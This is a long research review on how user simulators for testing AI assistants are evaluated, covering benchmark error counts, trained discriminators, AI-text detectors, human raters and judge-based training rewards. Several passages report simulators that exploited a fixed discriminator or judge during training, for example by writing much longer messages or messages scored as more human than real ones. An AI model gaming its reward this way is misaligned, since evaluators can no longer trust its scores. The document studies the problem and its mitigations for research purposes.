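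The assistant could still have caused a wrong command by misreading a correct request, but a model judge found that it chose the right type of booking 99.98% of the time and the right details 99.67% of the time. The success rates are stronger evidence that such errors were rare. With one simulator, 97.4% of the workflows finished without any deviation, so the assistant can't have caused deviations in more than 2.6% of them. Weaker simulators used the same assistant, so they must have caused nearly all of their failures themselves.

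Since a workflow fails after one mistake, Teja and colleagues also calculated a survival rate. If a workflow has $N$ steps and the simulator gets $k$ of them right before its first error, the survival rate is $k/N$. Qwen3 32B, the smallest model they tested, completed 25.2% of the workflows but got through 60.7% of the steps on average before going wrong. DeepSeek V3.1, the largest, completed 84.6% and had a survival rate of 93.0%.

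Simulators made most of their mistakes when they had to use information from earlier steps. They made 100% of hotel bookings and 98.6% of train bookings with the right details, but only 80% to 83% of taxi, restaurant and attraction bookings. The details of these bookings often depended on earlier results, as when a taxi had to leave an hour after the train. These figures overstate the difference somewhat, because bookings the simulator never reached count as wrong, and hotels come early in the workflow.

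Because success fell on longer workflows, Teja and colleagues tried a prompt that makes the simulator write down, before each message, the current task, the options it has tried, their results and what to do next. With a terse assistant, the prompt raised the success rate of Qwen3 235B from 72.6% to 93.2%. It helped at every workflow length, but success still fell with length by about as much as before.

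The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 label the deviations in the 137 workflows that Qwen3 235B failed without the notes. It found 304, and half of them were goal drift, where the simulator skipped a step, gave up on a method too soon or did tasks out of order. One simulator was told to try Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday in turn, but asked for Friday as soon as Monday failed.

Goal drift therefore makes up half of the labelled deviations, but not necessarily half of the failed conversations, since one conversation can contain several deviations. Another 136 deviations were early endings. These occurred in almost every failed workflow, so they reveal little about the original cause. A simulator that has lost track of its tasks may end the conversation as if it had completed them. The remaining 16 deviations were failures to use information from an earlier task. Teja and colleagues didn't check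 the labels against human judgement, so the proportions are less certain than the success rates.

### Counting errors by hand

People can catch mistakes that no one thought to write a check for. For *τ²-Bench*, an extension of τ-bench, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) had two annotators review each conversation in a sample where GPT-4.1 played both the user and the assistant. The annotators checked whether every user turn followed the general simulator guidelines and the task instructions, used tools correctly, and continued the conversation naturally and consistently. They classed an error as benign if the assistant could still complete the task, and as critical otherwise.

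| | Retail | Airline | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations reviewed | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| All errors | 20 (40%) | 47 (47%) | 8 (16%) |
| Critical errors | 6 (12%) | 13 (13%) | 3 (6%) |
| *Types of error* | | | |
| Breaking a rule about conversation format | 11 | 19 | 0 |
| Leaving out a constraint | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| Inventing or misstating a detail | 2 | 15 | 0 |
| Ending too early | 3 | 2 | 8 |

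More than half of the retail errors are format violations, such as using a tool and writing to the assistant in the same turn. The assistant can usually recover from these, so 12% is a better guide than 40% to how often the simulator ruins a test.

In the telecom tasks, the simulated user has a mock phone and can check its signal or turn off airplane mode. It reads the phone's state from a tool instead of making it up. Barres and colleagues credit this design with the lower error rate, and none of the telecom errors was an invented detail, which fits their explanation. The difference in critical errors alone, three against six in samples of 50, is too small to prove much. All eight telecom errors were the same mistake, in which the user output the marker for a transfer to a human before the assistant had made the transfer. A clearer instruction might prevent most of them.

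A later extension of the benchmark to banking produced fewer critical errors. In *τ-Knowledge*, Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) sampled two conversations for each of 97 tasks and gave them to two annotators with customer service experience. Of the 194 conversations, 4 (2.1%) contained a critical error. The improvement could come from the newer simulator model, GPT-5.2, or from the explicit rules it followed at important moments, such as requesting express delivery if the assistant asked about shipping.

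Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) instead used a model judge in *J-tau*, a Japanese version of τ-bench. They gave the judge only the failed trials, and it attributed each failure to the assistant, the simulated user or the evaluation itself. With GLM-5.2 as the assistant, it attributed failures to the simulated user in 5 of 150 airline trials (3.3%), 36 of 342 retail trials (10.5%) and 2 of 342 telecom trials (0.6%). The 36 retail trials made up more than half of all retail failures. Yano and colleagues suspect that the simulator follows its guidelines less faithfully in Japanese than in English.

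Some failures are caused by a badly written task rather than by either side of the conversation. Yano and colleagues found that about 10% of the airline and retail tasks in the original τ-bench were impossible or had no single correct answer. In some, the customer had several payment cards and the instructions didn't say which one to use, so success depended on picking the card in the reference solution. If the simulated customer names a card in such a task, an annotator could reasonably call it an invented detail, even though the problem is the missing instruction.

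### Why the counts are not comparable

The same conversation can count as a failure under one method and a success under another, so these figures don't show that simulators now make critical errors in 2% of conversations instead of 12%.

Barres and colleagues describe a retail conversation in which the assistant asks the customer to confirm a change to an order. The simulated customer confirms it and ends the conversation in the same message, so the assistant cannot make the change. The annotators counted this as a critical error. The conversation could still pass Gul and colleagues' rules for both coverage and termination, because the customer has expressed its sub-goals and produced the end marker. In a scripted workflow, it would fail because a command is missing. Under User Goal State Tracking, the result depends on whether the judge treats the change as incomplete or as attempted.

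If another customer breaks a format rule but still gets its order changed, Barres and colleagues would record a benign error, while Yano and colleagues would record nothing because they examined only failures. For the same reason, Yano and colleagues' method can't detect a success that depended on the user's mistake.

The totals also measure different things. Barres and colleagues report errors as a percentage of conversations, Shi and colleagues report conversations with at least one critical error, and Mehri and colleagues report the share of goal parts that succeed. A simulator that gets 90% of its goal parts right could still make a mistake in most of its conversations if each goal has ten parts. Teja and colleagues found 304 deviations in 137 conversations, all of which had failed.

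Even the most common type of failure depends on how failures are defined. Mehri and colleagues found that most simulator failures were policy violations and that simulators hardly ever neglected their objectives. In ARGUS, the best simulator had a lower pass rate on the group of checks for pursuing the goal than on the group for policy. ARGUS counts leaving too early as a failure to pursue the goal, whereas Mehri and colleagues give credit for an unfinished objective if the user tried sufficiently to complete it.

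Changing the assistant or the setting can also change how many failures are attributed to the simulated user. In J-tau, the judge attributed 36 retail failures to the user when GLM-5.2 was the assistant and 16 when Qwen3.5-397B was. In a version of the same tasks that relied on machine translation, again with GLM-5.2, it attributed 14 failures to the user, while the number attributed to the evaluation rose from 4 to 54. The simulated users may not have improved, because each failed trial gets only one cause. If a database lookup breaks in a conversation where the user also made a mistake, the user's mistake can go uncounted.

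To find out whether one simulator is more faithful than another, an evaluator has to run both on the same tasks with the same assistant and have the same judges label the results. The evaluator also needs to count critical errors separately, because a simulator can lower its overall error rate by learning the format rules while still leaving out the constraint that decides the task.

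## Judging naturalness with trained classifiers

An evaluator can check task fidelity against a list of sub-goals, but nobody can write such a list for naturalness. It would have to cover spelling, message length, how much users reveal at once, how they react to a bad answer, and many habits that people don't notice in themselves. A discriminator doesn't need a list because it is trained on real and simulated conversations.

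### Building a discriminator

Gul and colleagues start from ModernBERT-Large, a fairly small language model better suited to classifying text than writing it. For each task intent, they take the real conversation it came from and one that the simulator produced from the same intent. Half of the examples are therefore real, and both halves cover the same tasks, so the discriminator can't distinguish them by topic alone. They train on 3,200 intents and use another 1,000 to pick the most accurate version.

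The discriminator reads the user's messages and returns a number between 0 and 1, which evaluators read as the probability that the user was real. If real users produce a conversation $x$ with probability $p(x)$ and the simulator produces it with probability $q(x)$, the best possible discriminator returns

$$D(x)=\frac{p(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}.$$

A score of 0.1 means the simulator produces such a conversation nine times as often as real users do. The formula assumes equal numbers of real and simulated conversations. In a collection where almost everything is simulated, a conversation that scores 0.9 could still be more likely to be simulated than real.

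A perfect simulator would have $q(x)=p(x)$ everywhere, so its conversations and the real ones would all score 0.5. The best average a simulator can reach against its own discriminator, without exploiting the discriminator's errors, is therefore about 50%, not 100%.

Gul and colleagues removed the assistant's messages because a discriminator given them could identify every simulated conversation. ChatGPT had answered the real users in WildChat, whereas Qwen3.5-9B answered the simulated ones. The two assistants write differently, so the discriminator could tell the conversations apart by the assistant's messages without using the user's.

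Without the assistant's messages, though, the discriminator can't tell whether the user's replies make sense. If the dinner host writes "the second one sounds good" after the assistant has offered only one menu, nothing in the user's messages reveals the mistake. In *DIAL*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025) simulated users of a mental health chatbot and let the discriminator read both sides. That is a fair test only if the simulated users talk to assistants that write like the ones in the real conversations.

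### Testing the classifier first

Researchers were using trained classifiers to judge dialogue before large language models existed. *Adversarial Evaluation of Dialogue Models* (2017) trained a classifier separately from the model that generated the replies, to study how well it worked as a judge. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation*, compared the idea to the Turing test, with a classifier in place of the human judge. They trained dialogue models on film and television subtitles and measured how often the classifier labelled the models' replies as human. A classifier that could not distinguish the machine's replies from human ones would be right half the time.

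A classifier that guesses at random is also right half the time, so a bad judge can make any dialogue model look perfect. Li and colleagues therefore gave their classifiers four tests with known answers:

- Both sets of dialogues are human, so accuracy should be 50%.
- Both sets are machine-made, so accuracy should again be 50%.
- One set is human and the other consists of random lines, so accuracy should be 100%.
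- One set is human and in the other each reply is replaced by the line that came after it, so accuracy should be 100%.

The classifier used for the main results was off by 19 percentage points on average, and the most reliable one tested was off by 15.

A classifier that generally works can still label nonsense as human. When a dialogue model always chose likely words, the classifier labeled its replies as human less than 10% of the time. When the model sampled words at random according to their probabilities, the figure rose to 37%. One sampled reply, to a line about doctors testing someone's response to conditioning, was "objects pick objects up objects objects objects objects". Li and colleagues detected the problem by training a second classifier to distinguish the machine's replies from randomly chosen human lines. It was correct about 95% of the time for most of the models but only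 68% of the time for the sampled replies, which were little more connected to the conversation than a random line would be.

Evaluators of user simulators could run similar tests. Swapping messages between real users' conversations would be especially useful, because a discriminator given only one side of a conversation may fail to detect the swap.

### Three classifiers and a lenient rule

Gul and colleagues require a score of 0.5 or more from only one of their three classifiers. They train the first separately for each simulator, which makes it the strictest because it can learn patterns specific to that simulator. They train the second on conversations from all the simulators, including experimental versions of their own simulator. The third is Pangram 4, a commercial AI-text detector.

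The general discriminator is also more lenient because its training data pools many simulators, so conversations typical of only one simulator make up a smaller share of the simulated examples. Suppose a simulator produces a certain kind of conversation nine times as often as real users do, so its own discriminator scores such conversations 0.1. If 18 simulators contribute equally to the general training data and none of the others produces that kind of conversation, it is half as common among the simulated examples as among the real ones. The general discriminator then scores it 0.67, so a conversation that clearly failed now passes because the other simulators behave differently.

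| | Own discriminator (mean) | General discriminator (mean) | Pangram 4 (mean) | Naturalness pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 96.4 | 84.3 | 85.1 | 100% |
| UserLM-2.0 | 9.4 | 36.1 | 59.2 | 71.8% |
| Its starting checkpoint | 25.3 | 50.7 | 50.7 | 68.2% |
| UserLM-8B | 12.7 | 23.9 | 40.2 | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3 | 3.8 | 8.3 | 10.2% |

The first three columns are mean scores on a scale of 0 to 100, and the last is a share of conversations. As with average coverage, a mean doesn't show how many conversations pass, but it does limit how many can. Because scores can't be negative, the percentage of conversations that score at least 50 can't be more than twice the mean.

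The lenient rule protects real users. If the means were pass rates and the three classifiers made their mistakes independently, only about 0.036 × 0.157 × 0.149 = 0.08% of real conversations would fail all three, or fewer than two in 2,000. If the means are again treated as pass rates, requiring a pass from all three would reject roughly 16% to 34% of real conversations, which is too many for a test of whether someone behaves like a real user. Averaging also helps real users somewhat, because their score in the first column is the mean over all the simulators' discriminators.

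But simulators also get three chances to pass. UserLM-2.0 averages 9.4 on its own discriminator, so at most 18.8% of its conversations can pass it. At least 53 percentage points of its 71.8% pass rate must therefore come from conversations that its own discriminator labels as simulated. With that discriminator alone, the validity rate could not exceed 18.8%, compared with 46.2% under the lenient rule.

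The choice of classifier also changes the ranking. UserLM-2.0 passes slightly more often than the fine-tuned checkpoint from which Gul and colleagues trained it, and they conclude that the training improved fidelity without sacrificing naturalness. But both discriminators trained on WildChat users score the checkpoint higher, and only Pangram scores UserLM-2.0 higher. The general discriminator is the same classifier for both simulators, so a change of classifier can't explain the drop from 50.7 for the checkpoint to 36.1 for UserLM-2.0. By that measure, the training reduced naturalness somewhat, which the pass rate doesn't show because it counts any one success as a pass.

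A stricter compromise would set each classifier's threshold so that, say, 95% of real conversations pass, and require a simulated conversation to pass at least two of the three. In any case, evaluators should publish the share of simulated conversations that pass each classifier, since readers can't work it out from the mean scores.

### What Pangram detects

Pangram is attractive as an independent test because it has no particular connection to WildChat and nobody trained UserLM-2.0 to score well on it. It also has a good record on ordinary writing. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) tested an early version on ten kinds of text, including student essays, books, news and email. The company puts Pangram 4's error rate at about one false alarm per 24,000 human documents, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes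 only one mistake* (2026).

Real users in WildChat nevertheless average only 85.1, so Pangram must classify a good deal of their text as machine-written. One likely reason is that most of what people send to an assistant is instructions rather than documents. In *Pangram 3.3*, the documentation for an earlier version, Masrour, Spero and colleagues (2026) say the detector is meant for long pieces in complete sentences. They warn that bullet points, instructions and templated text cause more false alarms, and recommend removing human-written instructions before checking a text.

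Many messages are also very short. Masrour, in *Why does Pangram have a minimum word count*, explains that a few words containing a typical AI word such as "delve" aren't enough to show who wrote them, so Pangram requires at least 50 words. The natural dinner host, who mentioned the coeliac guest and asked for a shopping list, wrote 29 words in the whole conversation. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) found that Pangram's error rates rose only slightly on short passages, but it tested writing such as résumés rather than hurried questions to a chatbot.

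Gul and colleagues deal with short messages by joining a user's messages until the total passes 100 words, or using all of them if it never does. This gives Pangram more text to classify, though not always enough. But if a user's opening message is longer than 100 words, Pangram scores only that message. The simulator could then repeat itself or keep thanking the assistant in later messages without affecting its score.

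Shortness can't be the main reason that real users get flagged, because they score best on the simplest tasks:

| Sub-goals in the task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users, Pangram mean | 97 | 93 | 87 | 86 | 78 | 78 | 76 |
| UserLM-2.0, Pangram mean | 89 | 75 | 61 | 54 | 49 | 44 | 45 |

The other two classifiers score real users about the same at every length. People with complicated tasks probably write more lists and detailed specifications, which Pangram is prone to flag. Some may also paste in AI-written text and ask for changes. Pangram would then correctly flag the text, even though the user is a real person. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) makes a related objection to treating a detector's percentages as proof of where a text came from, regardless of context.

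Some of the simulators' decline on longer tasks may therefore come from the detector. Between one sub-goal and seven, UserLM-2.0 loses 44 points, but real users also lose 21. An evaluator who compares a simulator only with the fixed threshold of 0.5 will attribute the whole decline to the simulator.

### The same simulator with half the score

Pangram scores from different papers are not comparable. In 2025, Naous and colleagues reported an average of 80.2 for UserLM-8B and 90.2 for real users, which made the simulator look nearly human. In 2026, Gul and colleagues reported 40.2 for the same simulator and 85.1 for real users, a gap of 45 points instead of 10. The score for USP, another fine-tuned simulator, fell from 77.7 to 39.3.

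The two tests differed in at least three ways. Naous and colleagues scored only opening messages of 50 to 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), while Gul and colleagues later joined messages from across the conversation and included short ones. Naous and colleagues also took their real messages from a different collection of conversations, PRISM. Finally, they used an earlier version of Pangram, which returned a likelihood that the text was human, whereas Gul and colleagues used the fraction of text that Pangram 4 labelled human. The published figures don't show how much each difference affected the results.

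Pangram releases new versions of its detector quickly. Masrour and colleagues describe a correction to Pangram 3.3, made five days after its release, that changed up to 3% of predictions. Pangram said version 3.3 was three times as good as its predecessor at catching text from models told to evade detection, and a prompted simulator is close to being such a model. According to The Decoder, Pangram 3 was to remain available only until September 30, 2026, so evaluators may no longer be able to repeat tests that used it. Epoch AI, a research group that tested detectors in June 2026, notes that developers can also update detectors without notice.

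Another detector might give different results. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran 1,000 newspaper articles through both Pangram and its competitor GPTZero, which gave different labels to 118 of them. In 108 of those, Pangram labelled the article as AI and GPTZero labelled it as human. These were finished articles, which should be easier to classify than chat messages.

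Detectors also do worse when a model imitates a particular person's style. Epoch AI had models imitate 99 authors, and Pangram failed to flag 10.1% of the results. Fine-tuned simulators also imitate people, so a pass from Pangram is weaker evidence of their naturalness than you would expect from its error rate on ordinary AI text. To compare simulators fairly, an evaluator has to score all of them, and the real users, with the same detector version and the same method of selecting text.

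### Real differences that don't matter

A discriminator will use any difference between real and simulated conversations, including differences that evaluators created. For instance, most people in WildChat ask one question and leave, but the cleaned data contains no such conversations, so a discriminator can learn that only simulated users do this.

Simulated users have to stop after six messages, while some real users go on for longer. The discriminator can therefore classify any user who sends a seventh message as real, however well the simulator imitates people. Cutting the real conversations off at six messages before training would remove this clue.

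A low score can therefore mean that the simulator behaves unlike people or that the evaluator prepared the data badly. The evaluator can test a suspected clue by removing it from both sets and retraining the discriminator. If accuracy barely changes, that clue did not cause the low score.

The reference corpus matters as much as the clues. A discriminator trained on WildChat might well give a low score to a real airline customer who types a booking reference and a surname, since few people do that with a free chatbot. An airline would have to train a discriminator on its own customers' messages. It would also have to decide which customers to include, because a simulator that sounds like a frequent flyer could look artificial next to people contacting the airline for the first time.

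### Training a simulator against a classifier

A discriminator's score can also serve as a reward in training. Li and colleagues trained their dialogue models this way, and used separate classifiers for training and evaluation. The separation is necessary because a model trained against a classifier may have learned to exploit that classifier's weaknesses.

Gul and colleagues saw this happen. In early experiments, the simulator earned the maximum naturalness reward from a fixed discriminator within 75 training steps. It did so by writing much longer messages in fewer turns. In a later experiment with a fixed discriminator, the simulator again settled on a narrow range of message lengths and turn counts that reliably earned the reward. New classifiers recognised its conversations easily:

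| Training | Own discriminator (mean) | General discriminator (mean) | Pangram 4 (mean) | Naturalness pass rate | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No naturalness reward | 6.6 | 21.0 | 34.4 | 42.0% | 20.7% |
| Fixed discriminator | 0.8 | 3.2 | 10.1 | 11.3% | 7.8% |
| Retrained discriminator (UserLM-2.0) | 9.4 | 36.1 | 59.2 | 71.8% | 46.2% |
| Retrained, without rewards for coverage or ending | 2.7 | 15.3 | 78.8 | 81.2% | 19.0% |
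| Retrained, without the reward for ending | 1.8 | 8.5 | 68.7 | 71.0% | 18.1% |

The fixed discriminator did more harm than having no naturalness reward at all, as did using a model judge for the reward.

For UserLM-2.0, Gul and colleagues retrained the discriminator every 25 steps of a 156-step training run. Half of its new training data came from the latest 25 steps and half from earlier ones. If the simulator starts writing very long messages, the next discriminator learns to recognise them, and the older examples stop the simulator from going back to long messages later. The training records fit this explanation. Each new version of the simulator could fool all the earlier discriminators, while each new discriminator could recognise conversations from earlier in the run. Message lengths and turn counts sometimes drifted away from those of real users but then came back.

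Retraining clearly helped, since UserLM-2.0 scores higher on all three classifiers than the version without a naturalness reward. But the simulator still wasn't hard to detect. A fresh discriminator gives it an average of 9.4, so many detectable differences remained after the final step.

Zhu and colleagues retrain differently. Their discriminator estimates the probability $p_t$ that the user is real after each message, and the message's reward is the change in the log-odds:

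$$r_t=\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}-\log\frac{p_{t-1}}{1-p_{t-1}}.$$

If a message lowers the probability from 0.6 to 0.2, its reward is about −1.8. The researchers take the two messages with the lowest rewards, have the simulator write eight alternatives to each, and train it to prefer the best alternative if its reward is positive. They then generate new conversations and train a new discriminator on them. Three rounds made the simulated conversations much harder to detect and restored some of the variety in wording that ordinary fine-tuning had removed.

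Zhu and colleagues argue that this design prevents the simulator from exploiting the discriminator, because the simulator learns from a fixed set of comparisons in each round instead of searching freely for a higher score. The design does leave less room for exploitation, but the discriminator still selects the best of the eight alternatives, so a systematic bias toward longer messages, for example, could enter the training data in every round.

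The last two rows of the table show that a high pass rate can come mostly from one classifier. The version without rewards for coverage or ending has the highest pass rate, but its means on the two discriminators are so low that at most 5.4% of its conversations can pass the first and at most 30.6% the second. At least 45% must therefore have passed on Pangram alone, and the share is probably much higher, given Pangram's mean of 78.8.

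The reason may be how these conversations end. This simulator usually failed to output the end marker, so most of its conversations ran to the six-message limit. A discriminator that processes every user message can detect this, whereas Pangram may have processed only about the first hundred words. The version that lacks only the ending reward shows the same pattern. Its pass rate is almost identical to UserLM-2.0's, but both discriminators recognise it far more easily.

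Dropping the coverage reward also reduced coverage less than one might expect, because the discriminator used in training takes the task intent as input along with the user's messages. A language model wrote the intents from the real conversations, so the two always match, and the discriminator probably learned to reward simulated users that did what the intent described. Gul and colleagues left the intent out of the discriminators used in the final evaluation so that a conversation would not be penalized twice for poor coverage.

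### A simulator its discriminator could not detect

*AutoSim* (Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer, 2026) simulates people who search for information by talking to a search system. It reports the discriminator's performance as the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the discriminator scores a randomly chosen real message higher than a randomly chosen simulated one. An AUC of 1 means it always scores the real message higher, and 0.5 means it can't tell them apart.

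With an ordinary prompt, the simulator's messages averaged 37.5 words, compared with 12.8 for real users, and the AUC was 0.88. The researchers tried asking for short messages, improving the prompt automatically over several rounds, and including real messages as examples. None of these prompts brought the AUC much below 0.85. With real messages as examples, the simulator's messages almost exactly matched the real average length, yet the AUC was 0.94. Fine-tuning a small model on real messages lowered the AUC to 0.45, and further training against a discriminator made little difference.

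The test used 82 real messages and two simulated ones for each. With samples of that size, chance alone would typically move the AUC by about 0.04, so an AUC slightly below 0.5 doesn't mean that the simulated messages are more humanlike than the real ones.

Zerhoudi and colleagues also checked that the discriminator wasn't simply weak. They trained a second, stronger classifier, which reached an AUC of 0.94 on the ordinary prompt but only 0.51 on the fine-tuned simulator. The same classifier separated real messages from copies with slightly altered politeness with an AUC of 0.99. This is good evidence that it can detect a small, consistent change in wording. It also shows that a discriminator's success can mean little, because a slightly more polite user is still a plausible one.

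The fine-tuned simulator did have a narrower vocabulary than real users. Only 54% of its two-word sequences were distinct, compared with 84% of theirs. A classifier that reads one message at a time can easily miss this, since each message may look normal even if the simulator overuses the same phrases.

This result is much better than UserLM-2.0's 9.4 on its own discriminator, but the tests differ in difficulty. The AutoSim discriminator was trained on a few hundred short messages, while Gul and colleagues trained theirs on thousands of whole conversations. A discriminator also has more evidence when it reads more messages. Suppose each message is twice as likely to come from the simulator as from a real user, independently of the others. After one message, the discriminator should give a probability of 1/3 that the user is real. After five, the odds are 32 to 1 in favour of the simulator,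 and the probability falls to 0.03. A simulator can therefore be hard to tell from a person in any single message but easy to recognise by the end of the conversation.

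## Judging naturalness with human raters and model judges

An evaluator can ask a person or a model judge whether a simulated user seems real, instead of training a classifier. There are three common ways to ask. The rater can score one conversation on a scale, for instance from 1 (sounds like a machine) to 5 (sounds like a person). The rater can also label one conversation as real or simulated, or compare a real conversation with a simulated one and pick the real one.

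In the paired format, raters would pick a perfect simulator's conversation 50% of the time, because nothing would distinguish it from the real one. In the other two formats, a perfect simulator would get whatever score the same raters give real conversations. If raters label 70% of real conversations as real, they should also label 70% of the simulator's conversations as real. A simulator that gets 95% is unrealistic, because it fits the raters' idea of a person better than actual people do.

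Pairs also stop a suspicious rater from labelling everything as simulated. But, as with a classifier, a result of 50% is weak evidence of naturalness until the same raters have detected a simulator they should be able to detect. The dinner host who opens with a formal list of requirements would be a good control.

### Experienced and inexperienced readers

Some people are much better than others at recognising machine-written text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) had nine people read 60 articles, half of them written by GPT-4o. Four never used language models, or used them only for tasks other than writing. They flagged 56.7% of the machine-written articles and just over half of the human ones. Their accuracy was close to chance, but they rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5. The other five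 often used language models for writing. Without any training or feedback, they flagged 92.7% of the machine-written articles and about 4% of the human ones.

These five readers went on to judge another 240 articles, some written by a model instructed to avoid the usual signs of AI writing. Their majority vote was wrong about only one of the 300 articles. Individually, they were less reliable. One identified as AI-written 17% of the articles by o1-pro, an OpenAI reasoning model, and none of those written under these instructions. This reader took contractions, slang and words like "just" and "actually" as signs of a human author. Such cues are unreliable for judging user simulators, since the usual prompt tells the model to make typos and be lazy.

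The inexperienced readers also mistakenly treated any fancy word as a sign of AI, whereas the experienced ones knew which words models overuse. But even the experienced readers sometimes mistook human writing for AI because it contained "crucial" or "delve". The inexperienced readers wrongly thought that people were more likely than models to write grammatically correct sentences.

Probably no one could do as well on chat messages. The articles were professionally edited and several hundred words long, and the experienced readers relied mostly on vocabulary and sentence structure, and less on quotations and originality. A message like "shopping list pls" contains almost none of these clues. Expert readers are also expensive. At the $2 per article that Russell and colleagues paid, having five readers judge each of 2,000 conversations would cost $20,000 for every simulator tested.

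### Judging simulated students

In *Assessing Dialog System User Simulation Evaluation Measures Using Human Judges*, Ai and Litman (2008) asked thirty college students to read conversations between a student and a physics tutoring program and decide whether the student was human or simulated by a computer. The judges had all taken a physics course. They read 180 conversations, with two judges for each.

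Three simulators supplied 135 of the conversations. All of them reused real students' answers, so only the choice of answer could reveal that a conversation was simulated. The random simulator picked any student's answer to any question. The correctness simulator answered each question correctly as often as real students had. The cluster simulator also based its choice on whether the simulated student had correctly answered an earlier question on the same topic.

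| Who played the student | Judged human | Can't tell | Judged computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real student | 48.9% | 28.9% | 22.2% |
| Cluster simulator | 43.3% | 31.1% | 25.6% |
| Correctness simulator | 41.1% | 26.7% | 32.2% |
| Random simulator | 20.0% | 28.9% | 51.1% |

Judges recognised real students as human less than half the time, so a simulator that had to be judged human 100% of the time would need to score more than twice as high as real students.

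Ai and Litman report the judges' accuracy as 39.44%, which is below chance because they counted "can't tell" as a mistake. Of the 256 ratings that gave a definite answer, 142 (55%) were right.

The two judges of a conversation hardly agreed with each other. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases in which the raters agree and $p_e$ is the share in which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The judges gave the same answer for 35.0% of the conversations, and chance alone would have produced 33.5%, so kappa was 0.022. They agreed better on narrower questions about single answers, such as whether an answer was relevant, where kappa was between 0.37 and 0.41.

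Some of the disagreement came from short conversations, which 21% of the judges found hard to rate, and some came from false beliefs about people. About 16% of the judges thought that humans write longer answers, and 9% thought that only a human would admit to not knowing something. The first belief would be especially harmful with today's simulators, because a rater who holds it would tend to choose the machine as the human. In the test set that Gul and colleagues used, real users wrote a median of 34 words for each sub-goal they expressed, while the simulators wrote between 54 and 315.

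Ai and Litman point out that the pooled ratings still put the four kinds of student in the expected order, but this is mostly due to the random simulator, the only one that differed significantly from real students. Judges called the real students human in 44 of 90 ratings, the cluster simulator in 39 of 90 and the correctness simulator in 37 of 90.

Enough ratings like these can help rank simulators, but they can't reliably show whether an individual conversation meets the naturalness condition for validity. With a kappa near zero, whether a conversation passed would depend mainly on who rated it.

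### Model judges in training

A model judge is cheap enough to run on every conversation. Russell and colleagues also tested one, giving GPT-4o a guide to the signs that their experienced readers looked for. Their best version caught 78% of the machine-written articles and wrongly flagged about 11% of the human ones. It caught nearly all the articles written by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 3% of the disguised ones by o1-pro.

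Gul and colleagues cite this study as evidence that prompted judges are ineffective at separating real users' text from AI text. That claim is broader than the study's findings, because the study tested articles rather than user messages, its judges were models from 2024, and they did well on text that nobody had disguised. Gul and colleagues' own tests are more relevant.

Gul and colleagues built two judges from Qwen3.5-9B, the small model that also checked quality and coverage during training. Both judges saw the task intent, the user's messages and three worked examples. The first scored a conversation's naturalness from 1 to 5, and the second picked the real conversation from a pair. The test conversations came from real users, a prompted simulator and a fine-tuned one. The correct score was 5 for every real conversation and 1 for every prompted one, and the researchers scored the fine-tuned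 simulator's conversations by hand.

They tried ten sets of worked examples for each judge and kept the best. The best scale judge was off by 1.2 points on average, which may have been only slightly better than a judge that ignored the conversation and always answered 3. Such a judge would be off by 2 points on the real and prompted conversations. Its average error would be 1.33 if each source supplied a third of the sample and every fine-tuned conversation deserved exactly 3.

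The best pair judge picked the real conversation 71% of the time, which is better than guessing. But some of those pairs were probably easy, because prompted simulators are so polished that they are easier to spot. If half the pairs contained a prompted simulator and the judge got all of those right, it would have been right about only 42% of the pairs with a fine-tuned simulator, where evaluators most need help.

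Gul and colleagues then trained a simulator with each judge's verdict as the naturalness reward:

| Naturalness reward | Average coverage | Ended properly | Naturalness pass rate | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale judge | 91.6% | 80.7% | 14.0% | 10.5% |
| Pair judge | 92.8% | 32.2% | 24.5% | 7.0% |
| Fixed discriminator | 88.7% | 73.4% | 11.3% | 7.8% |
| None | 90.4% | 56.2% | 42.0% | 20.7% |

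The checkpoint that all these simulators started from had a naturalness pass rate of 68.2%, so training with either judge made the simulators far less natural. Training with either judge also gave worse results than training with no naturalness reward. By the end of training, the simulators' messages had grown to as many as 400 words on average. A judge that scores longer messages slightly higher could cause this. The simulators in the table may have been less wordy, since Gul and colleagues took the checkpoints with good coverage and evaluated those whose message lengths and turn counts were closest to those of real users.

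The pair judge produced a more natural simulator than the scale judge did, but that simulator had a lower validity rate (7.0%), partly because most of its conversations never ended properly.

Gul and colleagues conclude that a model judge can't infer how a whole population of users behaves from a few examples or instructions, and they encourage other researchers to limit the use of model judges for naturalness. The table supports a narrower conclusion, that there is good reason not to train a simulator against any judge that stays the same. The fixed discriminator had learned from thousands of real conversations, yet the simulator trained against it was even less natural than the two trained with judges. Retraining the discriminator as the simulator changed solved this problem, but nobody updated the judges in the same way. The results are weaker evidence against using a judge once, to evaluate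 a finished simulator that was never trained against it.

### A Turing test as the reward

There is also evidence in favour of model judges. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, trained a simulator with a pair judge and got much better results. Their simulator imitates a particular person. It reads a few of that person's earlier conversations and the current one so far, then writes the next message. The judge sees the same material along with the person's real message and the simulated one, in random order, and gives a score $s$ from 1 (the real message is clearly the human's) to 7 (the simulated one is). The reward is

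$$r=\frac{\min(s,5)-1}{6}.$$

The cap at 5 is there because, in early experiments, the simulator learned to write messages that the judge rated as much more human than the real ones. A second safeguard penalizes messages much shorter or longer than the person's own. In chat, the simulator loses reward if its message is less than 0.6 or more than 1.4 times as long as the real one. This discourages the 400-word messages that Gul and colleagues saw.

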